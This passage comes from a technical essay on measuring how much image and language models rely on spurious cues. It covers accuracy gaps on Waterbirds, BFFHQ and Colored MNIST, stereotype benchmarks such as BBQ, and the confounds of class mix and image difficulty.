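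For the tennis rackets, worst-group accuracy is 41.2%, far below the conflicting accuracy of 70.4%, because the conflicting set also includes the easy photographs of people without rackets. Worst-group accuracy can also be low when there is no gap. A network that gets 60% of every cell right has a worst-group accuracy of 60% and no gap. A network that gets 60% right in one conflicting cell and 100% in the other three cells has the same worst-group accuracy but a gap of 20 points.

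Asael and colleagues use the drop in accuracy from the whole test set to a hard subset to check whether a debiasing method has removed a model's reliance on the hypothesis sentence. Their model estimates the probability of the premise given the hypothesis and each possible label, and treats the three labels as equally likely beforehand. Its accuracy on SNLI was 65.86% on the whole test set and 66.74% on the hard subset, a rise of 0.88 points. The ordinary model's accuracy dropped by 9.94 points, although it was far more accurate on both sets. They also measure how strongly a model's predictions correlate with those of a model that sees only the hypothesis, which gives a second sign of reliance that does not come from subtracting accuracies.

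The spurious gap in *Spuriosity Rankings* compares images within one class, so it corresponds to the recall gap for tennis rackets. It leaves out images of other classes that the network wrongly assigns to this class because of the cue. In the five ImageNet classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the images in the top tenth of the ranking contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% in the bottom tenth. A strongly negative gap can therefore help identify images whose single label is incomplete or wrong.

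*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) adapts the spurious gap to multimodal models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. The question is whether an object, such as a fire hydrant, is in the picture. Perception accuracy is the share of "yes" answers when the object is there, and the hallucination rate is the share when it is not. The gap in each measure is the difference between its values with and without a cue, such as a street.

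To find the cues, they have the language model GPT-4 suggest up to 32 for each object. An object detector then ranks the photographs by how confidently it finds each cue. On COCO they compare the 100 highest-ranked photographs with the 100 lowest-ranked, and average the answers to three wordings of the question. The results for two of the five models were:

| Model, tested on COCO | Recognised with cue | Recognised without cue | Perception gap | Hallucinated with cue | Hallucinated without cue | Hallucination gap |
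|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 20.4 | 11.2% | 1.4% | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 10.5 | 6.8% | 0.3% | 6.5 |

If both differences concerned the same cue, G on a test set with cells of equal size would be half their sum, or about 15 points for GPT-4o-mini. But Hosseini and colleagues choose the cue with the largest gap for each object, separately for recognition and hallucination, so their averages describe the strongest cues they found rather than a typical cue. Picking the largest of many noisy estimates also tends to overstate the true value, although they report that their gaps exceed those from a random baseline. They say the results cannot be used to compare models directly.

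### Stereotypes in question answering

Tests of social bias in language models use a very similar subtraction. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses short passages about two people who differ in one respect, such as age, religion or gender. One passage introduces a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The model must choose one of the two people or "unknown".

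The passage comes in two forms. The ambiguous form only introduces the two people, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated form adds evidence, for example that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names. This evidence contradicts the stereotype that old people are forgetful, while the evidence in other versions confirms it. Each passage also comes with the opposite question, such as who was not forgetful. Asking both questions helps distinguish stereotyping from a general tendency to name one of the two groups.

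In disambiguated passages, the models that Parrish and colleagues tested were on average up to 3.4 points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype than when it went against it. For passages about gender, the difference was over 5 points in most of the models. *KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean version of the test, turned this difference into a standard measure called the diff-bias score:

diff-bias = accuracy in stereotype-consistent contexts − accuracy in stereotype-contradicting contexts.

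A perfect model scores zero, but so does a model that picks among the three answers at random and is right only a third of the time. *KoBBQ* therefore recommends reading the score together with accuracy.

The BBQ score uses the same formula as G, but it divides the samples on a different basis. For Waterbirds, the training data determine which samples are aligned. For BBQ, Parrish and colleagues used stereotypes documented in research, news reports and other sources, and did not measure how often those stereotypes occur in any model's training text. A positive BBQ score shows that a model is more accurate when the evidence agrees with the stereotype, but it does not measure a correlation in a known dataset.

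BBQ's own bias score looks quite different at first. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, give it for disambiguated contexts as

bias score = 2 × (stereotype-consistent answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1.

If the two kinds of context are equally common and the model never answers "unknown", this measure again equals the accuracy gap. The share of stereotype-consistent answers is A in consistent contexts, where they are correct, and 1 − C in contradicting contexts, where they are wrong. The average of the two shares is ½ (A + 1 − C), and doubling it and subtracting 1 gives A − C.

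The accuracy gap and the bias score can differ when a model answers "unknown". Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 consistent questions and 70 of 100 contradicting ones, and says "unknown" to the rest. The accuracy gap is 20 points, but the bias score is 2 × 90/160 − 1 = 0.125, or 12.5 points. *JBBQ* (2024), the Japanese version of BBQ, adopts the diff-bias score for a different reason. BBQ calculates the score for one kind of context from the score for the other, which can mislead if a model behaves differently in the two.

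*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with related ones that reason at length before answering. With disambiguated passages, the accuracy gap was 10.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.9 for its reasoning counterpart. With ambiguous passages, where the score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of counter-stereotyped ones, the reasoning model scored higher, at 6.6 points against 3.4. Luo and colleagues note that the models also differ in their training, so reasoning alone may not explain the differences. They report absolute values, which don't show whether a model favours the stereotype or its opposite.

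Vedula and colleagues found an even larger contrast when they replaced explicit group names with hints, such as saying someone has wrinkles instead of calling them old. The mean bias score of eight open-weight models rose from 0.05 to 0.31 for ambiguous passages, but only from −0.03 to 0.03 for disambiguated passages, where the score is close to an accuracy gap.

*BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in English and Bangla with stereotypes from Bangladesh. On passages adapted from BBQ, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were less accurate when the evidence contradicted the stereotype than when it confirmed it, so their gaps were positive. On passages written for Bangladesh, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered correctly when the evidence contradicted the stereotype, so there was almost no room for a gap. When the passages gave no evidence either way, all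 four models leaned towards the stereotyped person in both languages.

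## Whether the score describes the dataset or the network

Every accuracy gap comes from a particular trained network, but researchers also use gaps to describe datasets. For example, to show that training sets with 20% bias-conflicting samples are still biased, Lee and colleagues trained vanilla networks on such sets and reported the difference in accuracy between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples. They remarked that an unbiased dataset would ideally give a difference of zero.

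This inference from a network's gap to a dataset's bias rests on three premises:

1. The network learned its reliance on the bias attribute from this dataset.
2. Another network trained on the same dataset would have learned much the same reliance.
3. The gap tracks reliance.

The last premise can be false, because a gap can have other causes and a network can use a bias attribute without showing much of a gap. Even if the gap measured reliance perfectly, the inference would still need the other two premises, for which the evidence is mixed.

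### How the gap follows the training data

Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of network on versions of a dataset that differed in their conflicting share. Averaged over five runs, the vanilla gaps in percentage points were:

| Conflicting share | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Waterbirds | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 72.94 | 49.36 | 53.99 | – |
| 1% | 55.76 | 41.58 | 52.73 | 33.14 |
| 2% | 36.77 | 34.30 | 42.76 | – |
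| 5% | 20.12 | 18.20 | 34.62 | 16.29 |
| 20% | 7.28 | 5.10 | 19.53 | 9.09 |

(The original BAR test set has almost no aligned images, but Lee and colleagues used a version with 280 test images of each kind.)

The gap shrinks at every step in every column. Within a column, the architecture and the starting point of training stayed the same, although Lee and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate separately for each training set. The training images therefore account for most of the change, which is good evidence that these networks learned their reliance from the dataset.

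It is less clear which property of the images affects the gap. The BFFHQ training set always has 18,000 faces, so raising the share of bias-conflicting faces (young men and old women) from 0.5% to 20% also raises their number from 90 to 3,600. The gap may shrink because gender predicts age less well, or because the network has forty times as many of these faces to learn from.

Nam and colleagues' results for their own version of Colored MNIST provide a check on the table. With ten classes, a tenth of the unbiased test set is aligned, so the gap is ten times the difference between unbiased and conflicting accuracy. For conflicting shares of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, the gap is 71.9, 55.1, 41.6 and 24.6 points, all within five points of the table's figures. Both teams used a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, so the agreement shows that similar networks trained on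 similar data have similar gaps.

Comparing the columns with each other is harder. Colored MNIST has the largest gap at a share of 1%, but Waterbirds has the largest at 2% and above. The networks also differ. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, from random parameters for BFFHQ and Waterbirds, but for BAR they started from a ResNet18 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

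Wang and colleagues compared many more networks, measuring the spurious gap for 89 networks on 357 ImageNet classes. This is the difference in accuracy between the images of a class that show its misleading cues most strongly and those that show them least. The variance of the gap was 3.1 times larger between classes than between networks. The networks also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. They conclude that the training data matters far more than how a network is trained.

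Both figures probably make the networks look more alike than they are. The gap for each class comes from only twenty validation images, and every network is tested on the same twenty. If one of the ten images with the weakest cues is blurred, it can widen the gap for all 89 networks. That adds to the variance between classes and to the correlation between networks. A network's average gap is based on 7,140 images, so such accidents largely cancel out, but the average still ranged from about 10 to 30 points across networks. CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with text from the web, was among those that departed most from the general pattern. It did better on images with weak cues than its accuracy on the other images would predict. Since CLIP learned from different data, this fits the view that the data matter most, but it also means that ImageNet alone does not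 determine the gap.

### Correlations that do no harm

A strong correlation in the training data does not always lead a network to rely on the bias attribute. When Nam and colleagues linked digits with colours, the link harmed the network that named the digit but not the one that named the colour. Similarly, on Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy in naming the object fell from 80.00% to 22.72%, but accuracy in naming the type of corruption fell only from 99.62% to 98.34%.

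Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if a model trained on the biased data does worse on the unbiased test set than a model trained on unbiased data, and benign if it does not. They compare two networks with different training sets on the same test, whereas the accuracy gap compares one network's accuracy on two groups of test samples. Their comparison also requires an unbiased training set, which is easy to make from coloured digits but hard to collect for most photographs.

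The same coloured digits can therefore have a malignant bias when the task is to name the digit and a benign one when the task is to name the colour, because colour is easier to learn. The definition also refers to a trained model, so a bias could be malignant for one network and benign for another.

A score computed from the data alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, propose such a score. For each value b of the bias attribute, they measure how far the probabilities of the labels y change once b is known:

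magnitude(b) = Σ P(y) × log [P(y) / P(y|b)]

The sum runs over all labels, and the result is zero if b gives no information about the label. They also define prevalence, the share of samples whose bias value exceeds a chosen threshold in magnitude.

The Waterbirds training set, for example, has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds over water, 1,057 waterbirds over water and 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025). These counts give a magnitude of about 0.96 for a water background and 0.43 for a land background, using natural logarithms. Most of the birds are landbirds, so a land background changes the class probabilities less.

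On Colored MNIST, if all digits and colours are equally common, the magnitude is the same whether the task is to name the digit or the colour. At a conflicting share of 1%, it is about 3.8. Yet the digit network lost 46 points of accuracy and the colour network lost almost none. Magnitude and prevalence describe the correlation without reference to any network, but they do not show whether a network will use it.

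Measuring the prevalence of bias helps show how unusual the standard benchmarks are. With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 1 in the benchmarks, meaning that every sample has a biased value. For the link between gender and skateboards in COCO, prevalence was 0.08. On Colored MNIST, the vanilla network's accuracy on bias-conflicting samples was 48.5% when magnitude and prevalence were both high, 85.2% when only magnitude was high, and 91.1% when both were low. A large gap on a benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of the same network's gap when it is trained on data with a weaker or rarer bias.

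Plumb and colleagues found harmless correlations between everyday objects too. They chose 13 pairs of objects from COCO and built training sets of 2,000 images for each pair. Each object appeared in half the images, and only how often the two appeared together varied. For 5 of the 13 pairs, the network lost little or no accuracy on balanced data even when the correlation was close to perfect. The researchers then dropped these five pairs and compared debiasing methods on the other eight. Dropping them makes sense for testing a remedy, but the resulting benchmark makes correlation look like a better predictor of harm than it is.

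Conversely, their network for the full COCO collection relied on some objects that had no correlation with the target. People appear in 54% of the training photographs and in 54% of those with a toothbrush. Yet when Plumb and colleagues removed the people from photographs that showed both, the network's prediction about the toothbrush changed at least 40% of the time. The accuracy gap cannot measure this reliance, because samples are aligned or conflicting only when the object and the target are correlated. The network had started from pretrained parameters, so some of the reliance may have come from earlier training. Plumb and colleagues conclude that a correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a network to learn a spurious pattern.

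### Different networks trained on the same data

Different kinds of network often rely on the same attributes when several are available. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used training sets in which several attributes predicted the label perfectly. In one set of simple drawn shapes, a network could use colour, shape, size or orientation. The test images combined these attributes differently, so the network's answers showed which one it had used.

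Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All three relied on colour far more than on any other attribute. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The order stayed largely the same over ten runs from different starting points. They explain this reliance by how short a description each attribute needs, and their estimates of this length matched it well. Their account supports the idea that some attributes are easier to learn, and it measures ease separately from the reliance it is meant to explain.

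The strength of the preference varied more across networks than the order did. On the drawn shapes, the feed-forward network and the transformer used colour so exclusively that their answers matched the other attributes only at chance level, 33.3%. The ResNet also picked up some information about size, shape and orientation. Two networks may thus rely on the same attribute but have accuracy gaps of different sizes.

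Lee and colleagues used the same BFFHQ training data to test three designs for the deliberately biased network that some debiasing methods use. The accuracy gap was 39.28 points for a three-layer perceptron, 37.48 for a stack of four convolutional layers and 25.45 for ResNet18, so the network's design changed the gap by almost 14 points.

This evidence is weak, however. The experiment's other published results match the 1% setting, in which the validation set has only 20 conflicting faces. ResNet18 had 74% accuracy on conflicting faces and the perceptron 57%, a difference of three to four faces per run. The perceptron was also less accurate on aligned faces, so part of the difference may arise because it is worse at recognising age overall.

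Networks with different pretraining give a larger contrast. Mertia and colleagues kept CLIP's own parameters fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. They report worst-group accuracy instead of the gap, but this is enough to set an upper limit. Conflicting accuracy cannot be lower than worst-group accuracy, and aligned accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap is at most 100 minus worst-group accuracy. On BFFHQ, this gives:

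| Conflicting share | Gap of ResNet18 from a random start | Worst-group accuracy with CLIP | Largest possible gap with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49.36 | 78.00% | 22.00 |
| 1% | 41.58 | 82.80% | 17.20 |
| 2% | 34.30 | 87.60% | 12.40 |
| 5% | 18.20 | 92.00% | 8.00 |

At each conflicting share, CLIP's gap is less than half of ResNet18's. ResNet18's gap fell below 22 points only at a share of 5%, while CLIP's was already below that at 0.5%. The gap still depends on the data, since the limit for CLIP also falls as the share rises. But using the gap to measure the bias of BFFHQ would give very different results for the two networks.

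The spread is similar for the original Waterbirds training set. Of its 4,795 images, 240 are bias-conflicting, about the same proportion as in the 5% version of Lee and colleagues, for which ResNet18 had a gap of 34.62 points. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.30% for a vision transformer with ordinary training, so its gap is at most 10.7 points. The two networks differ in architecture and perhaps in pretraining, and the test sets may differ too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the smaller gap.

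On UrbanCars, Mertia and colleagues changed only the pretrained network, keeping the same training images and type of classifier on top. For cars with both an unusual background and an unusual object beside them, worst-group accuracy was 38.71% with CLIP, 62.90% with SigLIP and 80.65% with DINOv3. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images and text, while DINOv3 learned from images alone. These are single runs, but the 42-point difference between CLIP and DINOv3 is hard to attribute to chance.

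### When the bias comes from pretraining

A pretrained network can do badly on some groups before it is trained on the dataset. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a written description of each class. When Mertia and colleagues used it this way on BFFHQ, overall accuracy was 70.70% and worst-group accuracy was 37.60%. The BFFHQ training set cannot have caused that difference, and training a linear classifier on the most strongly biased version of that set raised worst-group accuracy to 78.00%. Low accuracy on one group does not by itself prove that CLIP relied on gender, but if it did, the reliance did not come from training on BFFHQ.

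Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models on UrbanCars without training them on it. Two of the models had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 31.2% and 86.4%. Across the models, worst-group accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the number of parameters and 0.41 with the size of the pretraining dataset.

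How the pretraining data is selected also seems to matter. Networks trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two averages cover different networks, so architecture may also contribute to the difference, which Sarridis and colleagues attribute to filtering alone. When they compared networks of the same family, those trained on larger or better-filtered collections also tended to do better.

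These results support the idea that networks learn their biases from data, but here the data are the pretraining collection. The UrbanCars training set still determines which test images count as aligned, although the networks never saw it, so the split is useful only if cars, backgrounds and objects appear together on the web in much the same way as in UrbanCars. The wording of the class descriptions can also matter. Sarridis and colleagues used words such as "sedan" and "pickup" instead of "urban" and "country", because those could also describe the background.

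### What the number belongs to

The accuracy gap is a joint property of the training set, the training recipe and the test set. The recipe includes the architecture, any pretraining and the way the network is trained or prompted. Changing the mix of test samples can change the gap even when the network stays the same, as with the tennis-racket detector of Plumb and colleagues.

If the test set stays the same, gaps can be used to compare training sets under one recipe, or to compare recipes, including debiasing methods, on one training set. Each column in the first table compares training sets for one network, and in each, more conflicting samples reduced the gap. These results apply to the conditions under which they were measured, so a training set that gives ResNet18 a smaller gap may not do so for a network that starts from CLIP.

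Gaps from separate studies are comparable only if all three parts match closely. The two versions of Colored MNIST nearly meet this condition, and their gaps differ by less than five points. The two networks trained on BFFHQ with a conflicting share of 0.5% don't meet it, and their gaps differ by at least 27 points. Comparing Colored MNIST with Waterbirds is even less reliable, because the task, the number of classes, the network and the test images all differ.

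To support a claim about a dataset itself, researchers would have to train several kinds of network on it, starting from both random and different pretrained parameters, and report the range of gaps. If they train only one network, it is more accurate to say that a ResNet18 trained from scratch on BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting samples had a gap of 49 points than that BFFHQ has a bias of 49 points.

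## What else can produce a gap

A network can have an accuracy gap without using the bias attribute. This happens when the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting test samples differ in some other way that affects accuracy, such as the mix of classes or the difficulty of the images.

### Unequal class proportions

Suppose a network ignores the background and classifies each kind of bird equally well wherever it is. Its accuracy is a₁ on class one and a₀ on class zero. If class one makes up a share p of the aligned samples and a share q of the conflicting samples, then

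A = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀

C = q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₀

G = A − C = (p − q)(a₁ − a₀).

A difference in class proportions between the aligned and conflicting samples can produce a gap even when the background has no effect on any prediction. The gap then equals the difference in class proportions times the difference in per-class accuracy. For example, if class one makes up 80% of the aligned samples and 20% of the conflicting ones, and the network classifies 95% of class one and 85% of class zero correctly, then accuracy is 93% on the aligned samples and 87% on the conflicting ones, a gap of 6 points.

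Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, prove the same relation for a different pair of groups. Their Theorem E.1 states that

accuracy gap = [P(Y=1)·P(Y=0) / (P(Z=1)·P(Z=0))] × |π₁ − π₀| × |TPR − TNR|.

Y is the class, and Z is 1 for the "majority subpopulation" and 0 for the "minority subpopulation". π₁ and π₀ are the shares of class one and class zero that belong to the majority. TPR is the accuracy on class one, and TNR, the true-negative rate, is the accuracy on class zero. Everything before the last factor equals the difference in class proportions between the two subpopulations, so this is the formula above without its sign.

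For Waterbirds, the majority subpopulation is all birds over water and the minority is all birds on land, so each contains both aligned and conflicting samples. Liang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a stronger spurious correlation produces a larger gap. This makes sense for their groups, because a stronger correlation means that more of the birds over water are waterbirds, but it does not carry over to aligned and conflicting samples. If Z = 1 marked the aligned samples, π₁ − π₀ would be the difference between the two classes' aligned shares. That difference is zero whenever the shares are equal, for example when 95% of each class is on its usual background, however strong the correlation.

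In the Waterbirds training set, the accuracy gap can depend heavily on which groups are compared. Waterbirds make up 85% of the birds over water and 2% of the birds on land, but 23% of both the aligned and the conflicting samples. Suppose a network ignores the background and correctly classifies 95% of landbirds and 85% of waterbirds. On this mix of birds, it would be about 8 points less accurate over water than on land, but the gap between aligned and conflicting samples would be almost zero.

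The theorem assumes that, within a class, the image contains no information about the subpopulation. Real photographs show their backgrounds, but the proof still works as long as the network's accuracy on each class is the same in both subpopulations. The theorem therefore describes the gap that remains when the network does not rely on the background. Liang and colleagues relate the theorem to an experiment in which the gap grew as they strengthened a correlation in the training data. But they kept the evaluation data fixed, so the class proportions in the test groups did not change, and the network's growing reliance on the correlation is a likelier explanation.

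An uneven class mix can also hide a gap. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, trained small networks on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the bias attribute. One network received only the photograph, and the other also received a yes-or-no input for earrings. Their average accuracies over 50 runs were:

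| Celebrity wears | Kind of sample | Share of photographs | Photograph only | Photograph and earrings input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Aligned | 52.0% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| Lipstick and earrings | Aligned | 15.8% | 84.1% | 95.0% |
| Lipstick only | Conflicting | 28.8% | 85.2% | 79.6% |
| Earrings only | Conflicting | 3.4% | 59.1% | 33.3% |

Lipstick wearers make up 23% of the aligned samples and 89% of the conflicting ones. In this natural mix, the photograph-only network is 82.5% accurate on aligned samples and 82.4% on conflicting ones, a gap of 0.1 points. When all four groups have equal weight, the gap is 10.9 points, because the low accuracy on the few people with earrings but no lipstick counts for more. Equal weights make p and q the same, which removes the effect of class proportions.

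### Unequal difficulty

Reweighting the classes does not help if the conflicting images are inherently harder to classify. Photographs that break the usual pairing may be badly lit or taken from an odd angle, or they may show an unusual example of the class. A person might also struggle to classify a picture of someone fishing with no water in view.

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) shows that a model can perform worse for one group even if it has unlimited data, does not know who is in which group and receives equally noisy measurements of everyone. Its example uses linear regression on two groups, one twice as large as the other. The quantity to be predicted averages 1 in the larger group and 4 in the smaller one, and the model sees it only with random noise added. The best-fitting line pulls predictions towards the overall average of 2, so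 it overestimates the quantity by 0.27 on average in the larger group and underestimates it by 0.55 in the smaller one. With the variances in the example, the mean squared error is 0.64 for the larger group and 0.90 for the smaller one.

Khani and Liang call the difference between the groups' average errors a statistical loss discrepancy. They contrast it with a counterfactual loss discrepancy, which compares a person's error with that of an otherwise identical person in the other group. In the example, the counterfactual discrepancy is zero because group membership has no effect on the prediction. The accuracy gap is a statistical measure, so it too can appear when group membership has no effect. In Khani and Liang's tests on real data, noise increased the difference in error between groups for school grades and community crime rates, where the groups had different averages and spreads,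 but not for law students' grades, where the groups were similar.

When a photograph is blurred, the best guess is the typical case, as it is with a noisy measurement. Unfamiliar content can also make a group harder to predict. Another example in Khani and Liang (2020) shows this without a spurious feature. The true value is 2z₁ + 2z₂, but z₂ is zero in the only training example, so the solution with the smallest weights is 2z₁. That solution is right for any group in which z₂ is always zero and wrong for a group in which z₂ varies.

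Khani and Liang's experiments with trained models provide less direct evidence. The photograph-only network in the lipstick task received no earrings input, but earrings are visible in many photographs, so its gap of 10.9 points may still come partly from them. An experiment on detecting toxic Wikipedia comments removed the bias attribute more thoroughly, by replacing 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a neutral token. The largest difference in accuracy between groups mentioning different terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points for non-toxic comments.

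The remaining 28.4 points cannot come directly from the identity terms, which were no longer in the model's input, but other words may still have indicated the group. Khani and Liang also found biased labels, such as "toxic" for a comment that merely called a user gay, and comments that were toxic only in connection with certain groups. The figure is also the largest difference among 17 groups, some of which may have only a few dozen toxic comments, so chance probably adds to it.

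In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) isolated the effect of difficulty by removing any link between group and label. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and combined an easy task (telling flowers from aquatic mammals) with a hard one (telling carnivores from medium-sized mammals). A single ResNet18 was trained to put flowers and carnivores in one class and aquatic and medium-sized mammals in the other. The easy and hard groups were the same size and had the same class proportions. The network learned to classify all the training images in both groups, but its test accuracy remained lower on the hard group.

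Bell and Sagun also trained a separate network on each group to estimate how much harder one was than the other. Over 30 combinations of tasks, the accuracy difference in a ResNet18 trained on both groups together was 1.19 ± 0.12 times this estimate. For LeNet, an older and simpler network, it was 0.84 ± 0.04 times the estimate. A 10-point difference in difficulty would therefore become a gap of about 12 points with ResNet18 and 8 points with LeNet. They note that the simpler networks had low accuracy overall, which may be why these networks did not widen the difference. Two networks can thus have different gaps on the same test set even if neither uses a bias attribute.

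The same effect appeared with photographs of faces from FairFace, a dataset meant to be balanced by race. Bell and Sagun trained a ResNet18 to predict age, using the same number of faces for each race label and matching the age distributions. The network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled black. In all but one comparison with another group, the gap was larger than the difference in accuracy between separately trained networks. They also tested household objects from homes around the world, and accuracy was lower for photographs from the poorest quarter of households than for those from most other quarters. In that test they equalised the number of photographs but not the mix of objects, so unequal class proportions may explain part of the difference.

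Researchers can check for unequal difficulty by asking people to classify the test images. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, did this for tests of whether networks prefer shape or texture. In the older test, which combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. In the new test, the figures were 99% and 87%, so the difference fell from 36 to 12 points. A similar survey could compare aligned and conflicting photographs, but researchers could not simply subtract its result from a network's gap, because people may use the background too, and Bell and Sagun found that which classes are hard to tell apart varies even between networks.

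### Changing only the bias attribute

If the same objects appear in both subsets, one subset cannot contain harder objects than the other. Khani and Liang built a dataset of this kind by placing a second handwritten digit to the right of each original. The task was to name the left digit, and the right one belonged to the same class 90% of the time. A network that saw only the two images scored 94.8% when the digits matched and 64.1% when they differed. The left digits were equally hard in both cases because the pairing was random, so the 30.7-point gap must come almost entirely from the right digit.

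*Noise or Signal* (2020) applies the same idea to backgrounds. It compares accuracy on two sets of composites made from ImageNet photographs in nine classes. In one set, each object has a background from its own class, and in the other it has a random background. The difference in accuracy, called the BG-gap, ranged from 6.0 to 22.0 points across ten networks. One network's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 69.4%. If the random backgrounds come equally often from all nine classes, one in nine still matches the object's class. The gap between fully aligned and fully conflicting images would then be 9/8 of the BG-gap, or about 19.5 points for this network.

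Both sets consist of composites because cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere leaves traces. If the aligned set used original photographs, the BG-gap would include any accuracy lost to those traces. Even with composites in both sets, a new background can change more than the bias attribute. For example, a dark bird may be harder to see against a forest than against open water.

Another approach is to edit a photograph and see whether the prediction changes. Plumb and colleagues did this by hiding the people in photographs that contained a tennis racket. They prefer this kind of test for finding out what a network relies on because the two versions differ only in the edit, whereas separate groups of natural photographs probably differ in other ways too.

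The 63% rate of changed predictions includes both lost and gained detections, so it is not itself an accuracy gap. The network detected 86.6% of the rackets before the edit. If every change were a lost detection, its accuracy would fall by 63 points. If the changes included detecting every racket it had previously missed, its accuracy would fall by about 36 points. The 45.4-point gap between natural photographs with and without people lies within this range, which suggests that the people account for much of the gap. However, the range is too wide to rule out a contribution from unequal difficulty.

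The main objection to edited images is that the edit itself may change a network's prediction. Plumb and colleagues covered people with grey boxes, which do not occur in ordinary photographs. As a check, they repeated the measurement for other pairs of objects and found that covering one object changed the prediction about the other 10.0% of the time on average. They conclude that the unfamiliar boxes are unlikely to explain changes of 40% or more. The check is imperfect because a box over a person is often larger than one over a cup or a fork. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere in the same photograph would be a closer comparison.

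Edits are even less reliable for judging debiasing methods that train on edited images. If developers add photographs in which they have covered the people but left the racket visible, every grey box in the training data comes with a racket, and the network can learn to treat the box as a sign of a racket. Plumb and colleagues therefore measure their accuracy gaps on natural photographs. They rank those results above the edit test because that test depends on how the experimenters make the edits, and a network can easily do well on one type of edit after training on it.

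Natural photographs, however, bring back the problem of unequal difficulty, and sometimes there are too few of them. In a skin lesion dataset where the bias attribute was a coloured sticker beside the lesion, Plumb and colleagues found too few malignant lesions with stickers to measure accuracy, so they had to use edited images for that group.

If the bias attribute is a separate input, experimenters can change it without editing an image. Khani and Liang changed the earrings input and counted a prediction as correct only if the network was right for both values. Accuracy then fell from 85.4% to 58.7% for people with neither lipstick nor earrings, and from 95.0% to 76.4% for people with both. It did not fall for the two conflicting groups (lipstick only and earrings only).

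With equal weight on all four groups, the network's gap is 33.8 points. Giving the aligned groups the wrong earrings input lowers their accuracy by an average of 22.7 points, assuming that the switch never corrects an error. The input therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. The other 11.1 points could come from earrings visible in the photographs or from harder images. The separately trained network that saw only the photographs had a similar gap of 10.9 points.

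### Subtracting the gap of a reference network

When neither composites nor edits are practical, a possible correction is to train a second network on data without the link between label and bias attribute. This reference network should have the same design and be tested on the same samples. Any gap it has should then come from the test samples rather than from a learned link, and can be subtracted:

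corrected gap = gap of the network under test − gap of the reference network.

This example uses invented numbers, not published results. If the network under test scores 97% on aligned samples and 62% on conflicting ones, and the reference network scores 94% and 86%, their gaps are 35 and 8 points. Subtracting the second from the first gives a corrected gap of 27 points.

The subtraction assumes that unequal difficulty adds the same number of points to both gaps, which may not be true. A network that uses only the background has a gap of 100 points on two-class data, all due to reliance. Subtracting 8 points would give 92, although the difficulty of recognising the birds had no effect on its predictions. Training can also widen a difference in difficulty, as Bell and Sagun found. If training multiplied the 8 points by 1.19 in the network under test but not in the reference network, difficulty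 would account for 9.5 points of the gap, leaving 25.5 for reliance.

Nam and colleagues published only the overall accuracy of their networks trained on unbiased data, but this is enough to calculate the largest possible correction. On Colored MNIST, such a network scored 96.41%. If all its errors were on the conflicting images, which make up nine-tenths of the test set, its gap would be 4.0 points, the largest possible. The network trained on data with 1% conflicting images had a gap of 55.1 points, so the corrected gap is at least 51.1. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gap was 84.8 points and the same calculation limits the correction to 22.2, so the corrected gap is at least 62.6.

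The separate networks that Bell and Sagun used to estimate difficulty would not work as a reference here. In Waterbirds, the background perfectly predicts the type of bird within the aligned images, and also within the conflicting images, where the association is reversed. A network trained on either subset could therefore score highly on that subset without learning anything about birds.

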